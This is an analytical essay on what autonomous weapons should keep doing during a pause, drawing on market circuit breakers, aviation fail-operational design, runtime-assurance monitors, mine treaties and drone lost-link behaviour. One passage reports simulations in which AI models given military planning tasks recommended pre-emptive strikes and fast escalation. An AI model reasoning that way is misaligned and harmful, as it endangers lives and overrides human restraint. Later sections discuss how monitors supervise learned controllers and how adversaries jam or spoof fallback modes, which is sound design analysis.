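# What autonomous weapons should keep doing when they are paused: fail-safe, fail-operational and defense-preserving defaults

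## What a paused weapon can keep doing

Once someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon can pick out targets and fire at them without further human action. Navies and armies have used such weapons for decades against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to aim at, and they want many more of these weapons. Brandi Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that the US Defense Department is organizing a command for autonomous warfare. A pause temporarily halts some or all of a force's weapon functions while the force stays where it is. People can order a pause, or software can trigger one. What the weapons keep doing during a pause is their default state, which designers have to choose in advance.

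Suppose two fleets with automated weapons are patrolling the same strait. A drone from one fleet strays off course, and a ship in the other shoots it down. Software on the drone's side classes the shot as the start of an attack, and within a minute both fleets have fired missiles that neither admiral wanted. Both governments order a pause. The strike missiles clearly have to stop, but should the ships' missile defenses stay on? If they go off, every ship is exposed to missiles already in the air and to an opponent who ignores the order. If they stay on, each admiral faces an adversary with its radars running and its launchers loaded, who could attack again while still protected by its own defenses. Nobody on the bridge has time to weigh these risks, so the ships follow whatever default the developers wrote into the software years earlier.

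### Why anyone would pause a machine-speed fight

The argument for pausing autonomous weapons rests largely on an analogy with the stock market. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index dropped about 9 percent, most of it within minutes, as automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales. It then recovered much of the loss. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that weapons could produce a "flash war" in the same way. One side's system responds to a stray shot within a fraction of a second, the other side's system responds to that, and the exchange becomes a battle before any officer understands the first report. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), if several militaries adopt automatic retaliation, a false alarm could start a full-scale war. Nobody can say how likely this is,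 and Scharre still put the idea as a question in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The evidence consists of the analogy and of simulations, such as those that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites, in which AI models given a military planning task tended to recommend pre-emptive strikes and fast escalation, often without a clear strategic reason.

Some of the best evidence that a very short pause can work comes from the same afternoon. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, lost 5 percent in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 p.m. an exchange safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price steadied. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited its own safeguard, but the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations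 Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), written for the two US market regulators, reached the same conclusion. The pause stopped only the trades themselves, which matters a good deal for weapons. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during those five seconds. If the exchange had frozen everything, trading would have resumed with the same shortage of buyers.

A pause in battle has three purposes. It should stop the damage by breaking the chain in which each shot sets off the next. It should give people time to find out what happened, talk to the other side and decide what to do. It should also signal restraint, so that the opponent has some reason to hold back too. The market pause didn't need to signal restraint, because no seller had to convince anyone of peaceful intentions, and five seconds is plenty of time for a trading program. An admiral who wants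 to know whether a launch was a software fault may need hours or days, while the fleet remains within range. Even for markets, the advisory committee thought five seconds might not be enough if real news was driving prices down. Similarly, a pause is more useful when fighting starts by mistake than when one side wants a war.

### The trouble with switching everything off

An exchange can halt all trading in a contract at once, but no one can halt every side in a battle that way, as Brown, Gould and Hamilton concede in *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. They propose a treaty in which states would agree on a measure of escalation, which might combine the number of combatants, the spread of the fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the measure rose too fast, a circuit breaker in every side's AI systems would suspend or scale back attacks but keep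 surveillance running so that commanders could see what was happening. They admit that an aggressor might stay below the threshold and take what it wanted, and they would let defenders respond in proportion. They also accept that keeping a skirmish small may mean that defenders lose some engagements. A government might accept that risk more readily than the captain of a ship in one of those engagements.

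A ship that shuts down completely is vulnerable in several ways. Missiles already in flight keep coming, because many have no link for recalling them. The opponent may receive the order to pause late, ignore it, or have a faulty unit that keeps firing. A third party may also attack. Warships have been hit by missiles while their close-in guns, the automatic cannon that serve as a last defense, were off or in standby.

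In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained why this exposure matters even if both sides sincerely want to stop. He argued that the fear of keeping one's side of a bargain while the other side cheats undermines cooperation between states more than anything else. He used Rousseau's story of a stag hunt, in which the hunters will bring down a stag if they all hold their posts. A hunter who will starve without a meal that day is likely to run after the first rabbit, however much he trusts his companions. A well-fed hunter can wait and see, but a fleet with every defense off is in the same position as the starving hunter.

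*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) described a similar pressure on national leaders. In a war at machine speed, the fear of losing quickly could push them to escalate early, even to nuclear weapons, though autonomous systems might also buy them time. Commanders under similar pressure might delay a pause order, carry out half of it, or keep a way to override it. This is an inference from theory, not from any documented refusal. Suspicion alone could still defeat a pause, because neither admiral can safely honor it if each expects the other to override it.

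### The possible defaults

Complete shutdown is only one of the defaults on offer. Engineers and strategists have names for several others.

| Default state | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Goes to a state meant to cause no harm, usually by ceasing to act | A train whose brakes clamp on when air pressure drops |
| Fail-passive | Disconnects after a failure without a dangerous movement, and leaves the task to a person | An autopilot that lets go with the aircraft steady, so that the pilot can take over |
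| Fail-operational | Continues to perform the essential task after a failure | An autopilot that finishes the landing after one of its computers drops out |
| Fail-deadly | Attacks, or releases authority to attack, when orders or communications stop | Perimeter, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation if a strike cut off the leadership |
| Graceful degradation | Loses functions in a planned order, and keeps the essential ones longest | A hospital on generator power that gives up the laundry before the operating rooms |
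| Defense-preserving pause | Suspends attack but leaves some defensive weapons able to fire | A destroyer that locks its strike missiles and keeps its guns ready for incoming ones |

A single ship can combine these defaults. The destroyer in the last row has fail-safe strike missiles and nearly fail-operational guns. Whether a force can do this depends on its separability, the degree to which its defensive functions can run while its offensive ones are off. If both use the same radar and computers, a pause that shuts down one may cripple the other.

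After the flash crash, stock-market regulators introduced halts of at least five minutes in single stocks. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee soon noted that one erroneous trade could set off a halt, which would run its full five minutes even if buyers had already returned. It recommended a partial pause before a full halt, in which trading would continue within a band of permitted prices and stop only if nobody took the other side of a trade within a short time. A military counterpart would be a band of permitted targets. For example, a ship could fire only at whatever came at it within a few miles.

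### Safe against which harm

A weapon can do harm by firing or allow harm by not firing, and the term "fail-safe" tends to obscure the second possibility. A train can nearly always avoid harm by standing still. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, so aviation needs other terms, such as "fail-operational". Pausing a strike drone is like stopping a train, but pausing a missile defense can allow harm, as shutting down an aircraft in flight would.

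American policy focuses mostly on the harm that a weapon does. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons, aims to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that a system must end an engagement or seek further operator input if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A Senate panel approved similar rules in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that they call for methods of intervention or termination and for fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. The directive may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. These requirements suit a strike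 drone well, but if a ship's gun ends its engagement with a missile four seconds away, the missile will hit the ship, and asking the operator for input may well have the same result.

Financial markets fell into a similar trap during the flash crash. As prices swung sharply, many firms' trading programs shut down until senior staff could review and reset them. Each shutdown protected the firm, but together the shutdowns took buyers out of the market when it most needed them.

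A little arithmetic makes the choice explicit. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching object is a real attack, *L* the loss if the ship holds its fire and a missile strikes, and *W* the loss if the ship fires at something harmless. Firing is the lesser evil when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*L* + *W*).

If the two losses are equal, the gun should fire at anything that is more likely than not to be a missile. During a pause, though, a wrong shot may also restart the war. If that makes *W* nine times as large as *L*, the threshold rises to 90 percent. The probability that an object is a missile also changes during the pause. In the first minutes, with missiles from the accidental exchange still in the air, a fast object heading for the ship is probably a threat. A day later it is more likely to be a patrol plane or an airliner. So if designers fix one setting for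 the whole pause, it can be right at the start and wrong by the end.

### How a shield looks from the other side

A fleet that keeps its defenses on has a harder time signaling restraint because of the security dilemma. As Jervis defined it, many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any such navy could also raid coasts and cut off trade, so other countries had to fear it whatever the British intended.

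Jervis argued that the strength of the security dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. Nobody builds new forces during a short pause, so the part of this balance that matters is the first-strike incentive, which is the advantage a side expects from attacking first instead of waiting to be attacked. In 1914, Europe's armies rushed to attack each other because they believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. The navies, which faced submarines, mines and coastal fortifications, prepared to defend themselves instead.

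The other condition is whether states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Jervis thought the dilemma nearly disappears when they can, because peaceful states can recognize each other and will get warning when one of them starts to acquire the means of attack. The two conditions give four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell attack from defense | Doubly dangerous: striking first pays, and no one can prove peaceful intent | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly secure at once |
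| Observers can tell attack from defense | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; potential victims get warning | Doubly stable |

A defense-only pause ought to hold when defense has the advantage and observers can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Each fleet can see that the other has put its strike weapons away, and neither would gain much by cheating. If defense has the advantage but the postures look alike, the pause is a weak signal, though it may survive because neither side loses much by waiting. If offense has the advantage and the postures look different, the signal is clear but the pause is fragile, and its survival depends on each side spotting the return of strike weapons early enough to react. The worst case is when offense has the advantage and the postures look alike, because leaving the defenses on reassures neither side and both have a reason to end the pause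 first. Modern warships are close to this case, since the same launch cells can hold both interceptors and attack missiles.

Jervis's scheme fits automated forces imperfectly. He was writing mainly about what states acquire, and developing and deploying offensive weapons usually takes long enough for others to notice. Software, however, can unlock a strike missile in a second. If a pause exists only in code, observers therefore can't tell attack from defense, even if the strike weapons really are off.

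Designers can also influence which side has the advantage. Switching off every missile defense favors whoever shoots first, so a complete shutdown can increase both sides' incentive to strike first, even though it looks like the most peaceful option. Leaving the defenses on reduces that incentive, at least when both fleets have good ones.

A defense that only one side has can help that side attack or threaten others. Jervis pointed out that bulletproof vests are as useful to criminals as to the police. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive because they can only hit aircraft that come within range. In nuclear strategy, a state that could protect its cities from retaliation would be freer to threaten others, so some arms controllers opposed missile defenses around cities but favored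 them around missile fields.

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the interwar disarmament talks, concluded that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis agreed that no clean definition exists but thought Madariaga's view was too pessimistic. Forts, fixed guns and other defenses that cannot reach far into enemy territory pose little threat to anyone. Woodrow Wilson once wanted to arm merchant ships with guns only at the stern, so that the ships could not start a fight.

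By that reasoning, a paused force should prefer to leave on its point defense, the weapons that protect one ship, vehicle or site from an imminent hit. Area defense, which protects a wide region and can reach targets far from the defender, is harder for an opponent to accept. Jervis's description of the best conditions for cooperation is also a good standard here. A state should be able to survive the other side's cheating and still have a great deal to lose if cooperation breaks down. A ship with only its short-range guns running comes close to meeting that standard. The guns may well stop a stray missile or a small volley fired in breach of the pause, but they would probably not save the ship in a full battle, so its captain has good reason to want the pause to last.

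### Four questions for any pause

An order to cease fire may cover only strike missiles, or it may also cover drones and jamming, and it may reach some units later than others.

What continues? Guns and interceptors are the obvious candidates, but radars, surveillance flights and weapons already in the air also belong in the answer.

An admiral may be certain that a warship's strike missiles are locked, but the opponent sees a ship with its radar on. A posture indicator is anything an opponent can observe that shows whether a force is ready to attack. A software lock is a poor posture indicator because an opponent can't easily observe it.

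A halted stock reopens through an auction, which gathers the waiting orders and finds a price before ordinary trading resumes. A paused weapon needs a similar procedure, with a person authorized to lift the pause, a set order for restoring functions, and a check that its information about its surroundings is still correct. Even the E-mini's safeguard would trigger again if buyers failed to appear, and the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee feared a cascade of stops with only trading programs there to respond. Two fleets that restart their weapons without fixing the original software fault could be back in the same exchange of fire within a minute.

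## Aircraft that keep control after a failure

An airliner has to keep moving forward to stay in the air, and a pilot who cuts a flight short still needs many minutes of controlled flight to reach a runway. Aircraft designers therefore decide which functions have to survive a failure, and for how long. The designers of a paused fleet's missile defenses face much the same decision.

Aviation regulators use "fail-safe" more broadly than engineers who mean a system that stops when it fails. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), designers of a fail-safe system must assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. Ways to do this include adding backups and separating components so that one can't damage another.

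### Landing in fog

If an autopilot stops working near the ground on a clear day, the pilot can see to land by hand. In thick fog, the crew may see nothing until the wheels are almost on the runway, so an autopilot that simply disconnects after a fault could leave them only a few seconds to save the aircraft.

An automatic landing normally follows two radio beams from the runway, one for left and right and one for the angle of descent. Receivers measure how far the aircraft has strayed from each beam, a radio altimeter measures its height above the ground, and the autopilot steers. Just above the runway, the autopilot raises the nose to soften the touchdown, a maneuver called the flare. It may then keep the aircraft on the centerline as the aircraft slows.

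If two autopilots calculate the steering separately and get different answers, nothing shows which one is at fault, so both have to disconnect. With three, the two that agree outvote the third and keep checking each other. Another solution is to give each of two autopilots its own monitor, so that a faulty one disconnects and the other keeps steering.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts these arrangements into two classes in its *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022). A landing system is fail-passive if a failure causes no significant change in the aircraft's balance, path or attitude but the pilot has to take over. A typical fail-passive system compares two autopilots. A system is fail-operational if what remains after a failure can complete the approach, flare and landing. Three compared autopilots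 can do this, as can two with monitors. The American definitions, in the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, are similar, but they require a fail-operational system to survive the failure of any single component only after the aircraft has passed a designated point.

That point is usually the alert height, which EASA sets at 100 feet or more and normally no higher than 300. If a redundant channel fails above the alert height, the crew breaks off the approach and climbs away, unless the aircraft can switch to a kind of landing in which the pilots must see the runway earlier. There is still room to climb, and no good reason to land without a spare channel. If a channel fails below the alert height, the crew ignores the failure and lands. At 80 feet, for example, the landing will be over in seconds, and the remaining channels will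 almost certainly last that long.

A warship could use a similar rule during a pause. If one of its two fire-control radars failed, it could withdraw if nothing was in the air, but it should finish the engagement with the other radar if a missile was on the way.

Fail-operational systems must be far more reliable than fail-passive ones. In up to one in a thousand approaches, a fail-passive system may lose automatic control below the decision height, by which point the pilots must have seen enough to land. For a fail-operational system, total loss below the alert height must be "extremely remote", which on the FAA's scale means a probability between about one in ten million and one in a billion. Fail-passive systems can therefore support landings only with a decision height of at least 50 feet, while fail-operational systems can land with no decision height. After its first failure, a fail-operational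 system must behave as a fail-passive one.

EASA also requires that an aircraft be able to abandon the landing at any point down to touchdown. Its automatic climb-away must keep working even if the radio beams from the ground shut down completely, so it still works when the loss of those beams is why the landing was abandoned.

### One in a billion, and how to miss it

A catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left a budget of one in ten million for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft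 had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

(1/10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

These are round guesses, as the FAA's history of the number shows. The agency has kept the number because aircraft built this way have been acceptably safe in service.

No autopilot is that reliable by itself. Suppose that each of three autopilots fails once in 10,000 hours, so that the probability *p* of failure in any hour is 0.0001. The system stops working when two have failed, because the survivor has nothing reliable to compare itself with. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing two in an hour is about

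3*p*² = 3 × (0.0001)² = 3 in 100 million,

which is 30 times too high. But the last part of the landing, from the alert height until the aircraft has slowed down, takes only about 30 seconds. The crew would also have climbed away if an autopilot had failed earlier. Over 30 seconds each autopilot's probability of failure, *q*, is about 8 in 10 million, and 3*q*² is about 2 in a trillion. The alert height makes much of the difference, because the aircraft depends on its spare for only half a minute.

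Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three autopilots at once, such as a power surge or a bug in their shared software. The probability of losing everything in those 30 seconds is then at least 0.01*q*, or about 8 in a billion, which is some 4,000 times the earlier figure. A fourth autopilot would hardly help, since the same cause would disable it too.

The FAA's examples of shared causes of failure include small fires, leaking fluids, maintenance errors and sensors that feed several systems. If a manufacturer can't show that a set of failures is independent, the agency counts them as a single failure. No single failure may be catastrophic, and manufacturers generally can't justify an exception by calculating that the failure is improbable.

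Hidden failures can also make the calculations wrong, because a backup may already be broken when it is needed. The FAA wants designers to eliminate such failures where practical and to find the rest quickly. One accepted limit is that the failure rate multiplied by the time a fault can stay hidden should not exceed one in a thousand. Paused weapons are prone to hidden failures. A gun that sits idle for two weeks may no longer work, and a lock on the strike missiles may have failed without anyone noticing.

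### Losing functions in order

Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners are a good example of graceful degradation. The pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. The A330 has three main control laws.

| Control law | What the sidestick does | What protects the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Requests a maneuver, and the computers work out how to fly it | The computers prevent a stall, excessive speed, steep banks and overstress |
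| Alternate | Works much as before in pitch, but may control roll directly | Some protections disappear, which can include the one against stalling; warnings remain |
| Direct | Moves the control surfaces in proportion to the stick | The pilot's skill, with warnings |

The aircraft gives up functions that depend on data that is no longer reliable, and keeps steering for as long as it can. This order is sensible because a stall-prevention computer acting on false readings might push the nose down when nothing is wrong.

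On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account, based on the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the flight control system then rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switched to a control mode with fewer protections, as its designers intended.

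Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot who was not flying said that they had lost the speeds and were in alternate law. The other copilot had already begun to pull the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, then hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection. All 228 people on board died. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) reports that the bureau's list of causes began with the inconsistent airspeeds and included "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

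The A330 has three pitot probes, but the same ice could block all of them, which defeated the redundancy. The aircraft was still flyable, and valid speeds returned within about a minute. The handover failed because two surprised pilots, at night and in cloud, got an aircraft that no longer protected them from a stall. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid, and it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft stayed in alternate law to the end, although its speed readings had recovered.

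A ship that drops into a reduced mode during a pause could put its watch officer in the same position. Software that had been telling airliners from missiles might stop helping when the officer had the least time to do the job by hand. Officers can also misunderstand which mode a weapon is in, as Patriot air defense crews did in Iraq in 2003. So a degradation plan has to list the functions that survive, and designers also have to check that a startled person can manage without the rest.

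### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Control can pass from computers to people, as it did on the A330, or from a complicated computer program to a simple one. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the second approach in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller flies the aircraft because it performs better, but nobody can prove that it will always work correctly. A simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly runs alongside it, and a monitor selects which of the two is in control.

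Let *R* be the set of situations from which the simple controller can still keep the aircraft safe. At every check, the monitor computes every situation the complex controller could put the aircraft in before the next check. The complex controller stays in charge if all of them lie inside *R*; otherwise, the simple controller takes over at once. Engineers have to prove that the monitor and the simple controller work and that they have defined *R* correctly, but they need to prove almost nothing about the complex controller. This kind of supervision is called runtime assurance.

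The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, carried on F-16s since 2014, applies the same principle to human pilots. It continually compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to pass the last point at which it could recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

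Basic physics gives a rough idea of where the last point lies. A jet that flies at speed *v*, dives at angle *γ* and pulls *n* times the force of gravity, *g*, loses a height of about

*v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / ((*n* − 1)*g*).

A jet in a 30-degree dive at 250 meters per second loses about 210 meters of altitude in a 5-g pull-out. If it is upside down and needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 125 meters first. The system therefore has to act at about 335 meters plus a safety margin, and it can leave the pilot alone above that.

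The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked their goals, from first to last, as "do no harm", "do not impede" and "avoid collisions". Avoiding collisions came last because pilots fly low and fast on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept taking the controls. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the jet out of the dive that followed. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. An unconscious pilot would not have pulled up, but one who was late to react might have, so counting saves involves some judgment.

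Runtime assurance is especially attractive for controllers that use machine learning. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex, highly integrated system, and a neural network makes that problem worse. In 2023 learned software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Automatic limits could disengage the software, and safety pilots on board could take over. In May and June 2025 Centaur, an AI system from the German company Helsing, flew a Saab Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat, with a pilot aboard as backup. Saab keeps the Gripen's flight-critical software separate from its tactical software, so Centaur could choose maneuvers without altering the code that keeps the aircraft flying.

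Later in 2025 the US Air Force's two prototype drone wingmen, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, made their first flights. They have no safety pilot on board, so their onboard protections matter more. But preventing a crash into the ground is much easier for a monitor than deciding whether a shot is justified, because the terrain is mapped and the recovery distance can be calculated from the laws of motion. In the Gripen tests, Centaur only prompted the pilot to fire.

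### Where weapons differ

The crash of Air France 447 was an accident. The FAA's safety analysis covers external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but it excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. That exclusion matters greatly for a weapon. In the redundancy calculation, a shared cause accounted for one failure in a hundred, but an enemy who discovers that cause can trigger it at will, and the probability that all three channels fail together then approaches one. Majority voting won't help if a false radar signal produces the same error in every channel.

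An enemy can also exploit the fallback. If jamming makes a ship's defenses drop into a reduced mode, an attacker will jam first and fire afterward. An attacker also has a reason to make missiles look like airliners if a monitor locks the guns whenever an airliner might be nearby. Publishing a civil aircraft's rules for switching modes doesn't make the weather more dangerous, but an enemy could exploit a navy's rules, so the navy may want to keep them secret. Secrecy, however, makes it harder to reassure an opponent about what the paused ships will do.

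Aviation also has far better data, but the FAA says that component failure rates are still rarely precise enough for accurate estimates. It allows a factor of three when judging whether a result is on the order of one in a billion. Establishing that figure by flying, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of parts with evidence that the parts fail independently.

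A navy can measure how often a gun's motor or radar breaks down. It has much less evidence on how often the gun's software will mistake a patrol plane for a missile in a tense strait. If it kept its guns on through 300 tense days without a wrongful shot, it could conclude only that the risk of one was probably below 1 percent a day, and the next crisis might be different from those 300 days.

The biggest difference between aircraft and weapons is how other people view continued operation. Everyone wants a damaged airliner to keep flying. In terms of the firing threshold *W*/(*L* + *W*), where *W* is the loss from acting needlessly and *L* the loss from failing to act, an autopilot that keeps steering has a *W* close to zero, so it should nearly always carry on. A gun that keeps working can kill the crew of a stray patrol plane and restart a war. The opponent has to allow for that even if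 the gun never fires, so a fail-operational weapon can wreck the pause even when it works as designed.

### What a paused force can borrow

The one-in-a-billion target does not transfer, because it depends on failures that are independent, measurable and accidental. Several design habits do.

Separation is the most valuable of them. Aircraft designers keep redundant channels apart so that one fault can't affect them all. A navy that wants its guns to stay on while its strike missiles are off should likewise give the guns their own power, computers and, if possible, radar. This makes it easier to pause the missiles without the guns, and it leaves an enemy fewer shared parts to attack. Separate systems cost more and take up more space, and adding them to an existing ship may be impossible.

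A simple monitor with a narrow job is also worth having. It could block every launch of a strike missile during a pause, and let a gun fire only at an object that is closing on the ship within a set distance and above a set speed. Engineers could check such a rule far more thoroughly than they could check the battle-management software it supervises. The monitor would still depend on accurate sensor data. It would also have to check the order before the gun fires, because a shell can't be recovered after a mistaken shot the way an aircraft can be pulled up. The Air Force's ranking of goals is relevant too, because captains will look for ways around a monitor that often blocks legitimate self-defense.

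Aviation treats fail-operational control as temporary. Three autopilots need to last only until the aircraft is safely on the runway, and their reliability is credible because that time is short. In a defense-only pause with no end date, faults, false alarms and enemy probes accumulate for as long as the fleets stay within range of each other. The designers of such a pause should therefore choose an endpoint, such as a withdrawal beyond missile range, and a deadline for reaching it.

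## Mines and drones that lose contact with their operators

Treaties have set deadlines for unattended weapons since 1907, when Hague Convention VIII covered naval contact mines. These mines explode when any ship touches them, whether it is a battleship or a fishing boat. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, many mines broke loose and drifted along the Chinese coast. China's delegates told the Hague conference that these mines had killed five or six hundred of their countrymen.

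### The one-hour rule

Under the convention, a navy may lay a free-floating mine only if it becomes harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so when it misses its target.

These are fail-safe rules, and none of them needs a signal from the navy. A simple mechanism can detect that an hour has passed, that a mooring has broken or that a torpedo has finished its run, so the weapon becomes safe even if the ship that laid or fired it has sunk.

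The convention's rules are much looser for a moored mine that stays where it is. Countries at war need only do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must warn shipping about it as soon as military needs allow. A minefield across a harbor mouth could therefore stay live for years with nobody in control. The argument for these looser rules resembles the one for leaving point defense on during a pause, since a moored mine endangers only ships that come to it, and ships can avoid a minefield they know about.

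The convention was weak as law. It applied only if every country in a war had joined, and Russia never did. It also covers only contact mines, not modern ones that react to a ship's magnetic field or sound. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, but it still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their own practice.

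### Landmines that switch themselves off

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, sets numerical limits on how often a landmine may fail to become harmless, which the 1907 convention did not. These limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and to those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

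The two figures imply a third. If one mine in ten fails to explode on schedule, the backup may fail in at most one of every hundred of those:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

An army that scatters 10,000 mines may thus leave 1,000 unexploded after a month and 10 in working order after four months.

A single fault that disables every autopilot at once is a serious danger in aircraft, but a shared fault can make a mine safer. If the same battery powers the self-destruct timer and the fuze, a dead battery stops the mine from destroying itself but also from killing anyone who steps on it. Strike missiles in a paused fleet could work the same way, with a launch circuit powered by the system that enforces the pause, so that they can't launch if that system loses power. This design would be wrong for a defensive gun, which has to keep working when other parts fail.

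Failure rates are uncertain. The US military has put the reliability of its self-destructing mines above 99.99 percent, based on tests. It used about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, so only about a dozen should have failed. In 2002 congressional auditors reported that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found nearly 2,000 unexploded. That is far fewer than the treaty's 10 percent limit would allow for the whole war, but more than a hundred times the number expected from the tests. Some of the mines may never have armed, in which case their timers never started. A farmer who finds one of these duds can't tell it from a mine that armed, but the treaty limit doesn't cover them because it applies only to activated mines.

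Amended Protocol II also allowed a state to postpone the rules by up to nine years for mines it had already made. Belarus made a declaration under that clause in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". Most countries have gone further and banned anti-personnel mines under a separate 1997 treaty. However, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left that treaty since late 2025, and Amended Protocol II is now the main treaty limit on their mines.

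### What a drone can do when the link drops

A mine works alone from the start, but most military drones depend on a radio or satellite link to a pilot. Losing that connection, known as lost link, is common enough that crews plan for it on every flight. Large drones usually follow a preloaded route, and they may circle for a while in case the signal returns before flying home. Most lost links end harmlessly, but when The Washington Post studied major crashes of US military drones in 2014, it found that crews had lost the link in more than a quarter of them.

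Designers have five basic options, and each has a cost.

| On losing the link, the drone | What it gives up | What an opponent may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to base | The mission, and perhaps the secrecy of the launch site | A withdrawal, if it flies away from the opponent |
| Loiters and waits | Fuel, and safety from air defenses | A search for targets |
| Lands where it is | The aircraft and its technology, if it lands among enemies | A crash or an intrusion |
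| Destroys itself | The aircraft, and the safety of anyone below | An attack, if it explodes near people or ships |
| Continues the mission | The operator's chance to recall it | An attack that someone ordered |

A surveillance drone can sensibly return to base when its link fails over friendly territory. If the same drone is over a strait between two paused fleets, its direct route home might pass over the opponent's ships. The crew would have to update the return route whenever the situation changed, and certainly before a pause began.

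Even a carefully planned fallback can fail. On September 13, 2009, a US Air Force crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that can carry missiles and bombs, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone kept flying toward the border with Tajikistan instead of turning back, so an American F-15E fighter fired a missile that destroyed its engine. The crew then regained contact and steered the falling drone into a mountain.

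The Air Force could stop the runaway drone because it was slow and a crewed fighter was close enough. A paused force will need a similar way to stop its own runaway weapons, which is a reason to leave some defenses on even if it trusts its opponent. A ship that can shoot down its own side's runaway missile may keep the pause from collapsing, though short-range guns could do so only if the missile passed nearby.

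A drone that comes down in the wrong place can be captured. In December 2011 Iran announced that it had captured an RQ-170, a stealthy American surveillance drone, and soon displayed it on television, largely intact. Iranian officials said that their electronic warfare unit had taken control of it. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that the unit had jammed the drone's communications, then sent false satellite navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction.

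The dispute remains open. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas misled a small helicopter drone with false navigation signals. That drone relied on civilian signals, but military receivers can use encrypted ones that are much harder to fake, so the test shows only that the general method works. If the engineer's account is true, the drone's fail-safe routine delivered it to Iran. If the drone malfunctioned, it came down by itself and no self-destruct device ruined it. Either way, if a drone lands when it loses contact, the enemy may learn its secrets, so its owner has a reason to prefer one that destroys itself or carries on.

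Designers also have to decide what happens when the link comes back. A drone that lost contact before a pause may still be following orders to attack. When it reconnects, it should request new orders before doing anything else and hold fire until it receives them. Otherwise, it could restart the fighting before its operator notices that it has reconnected.

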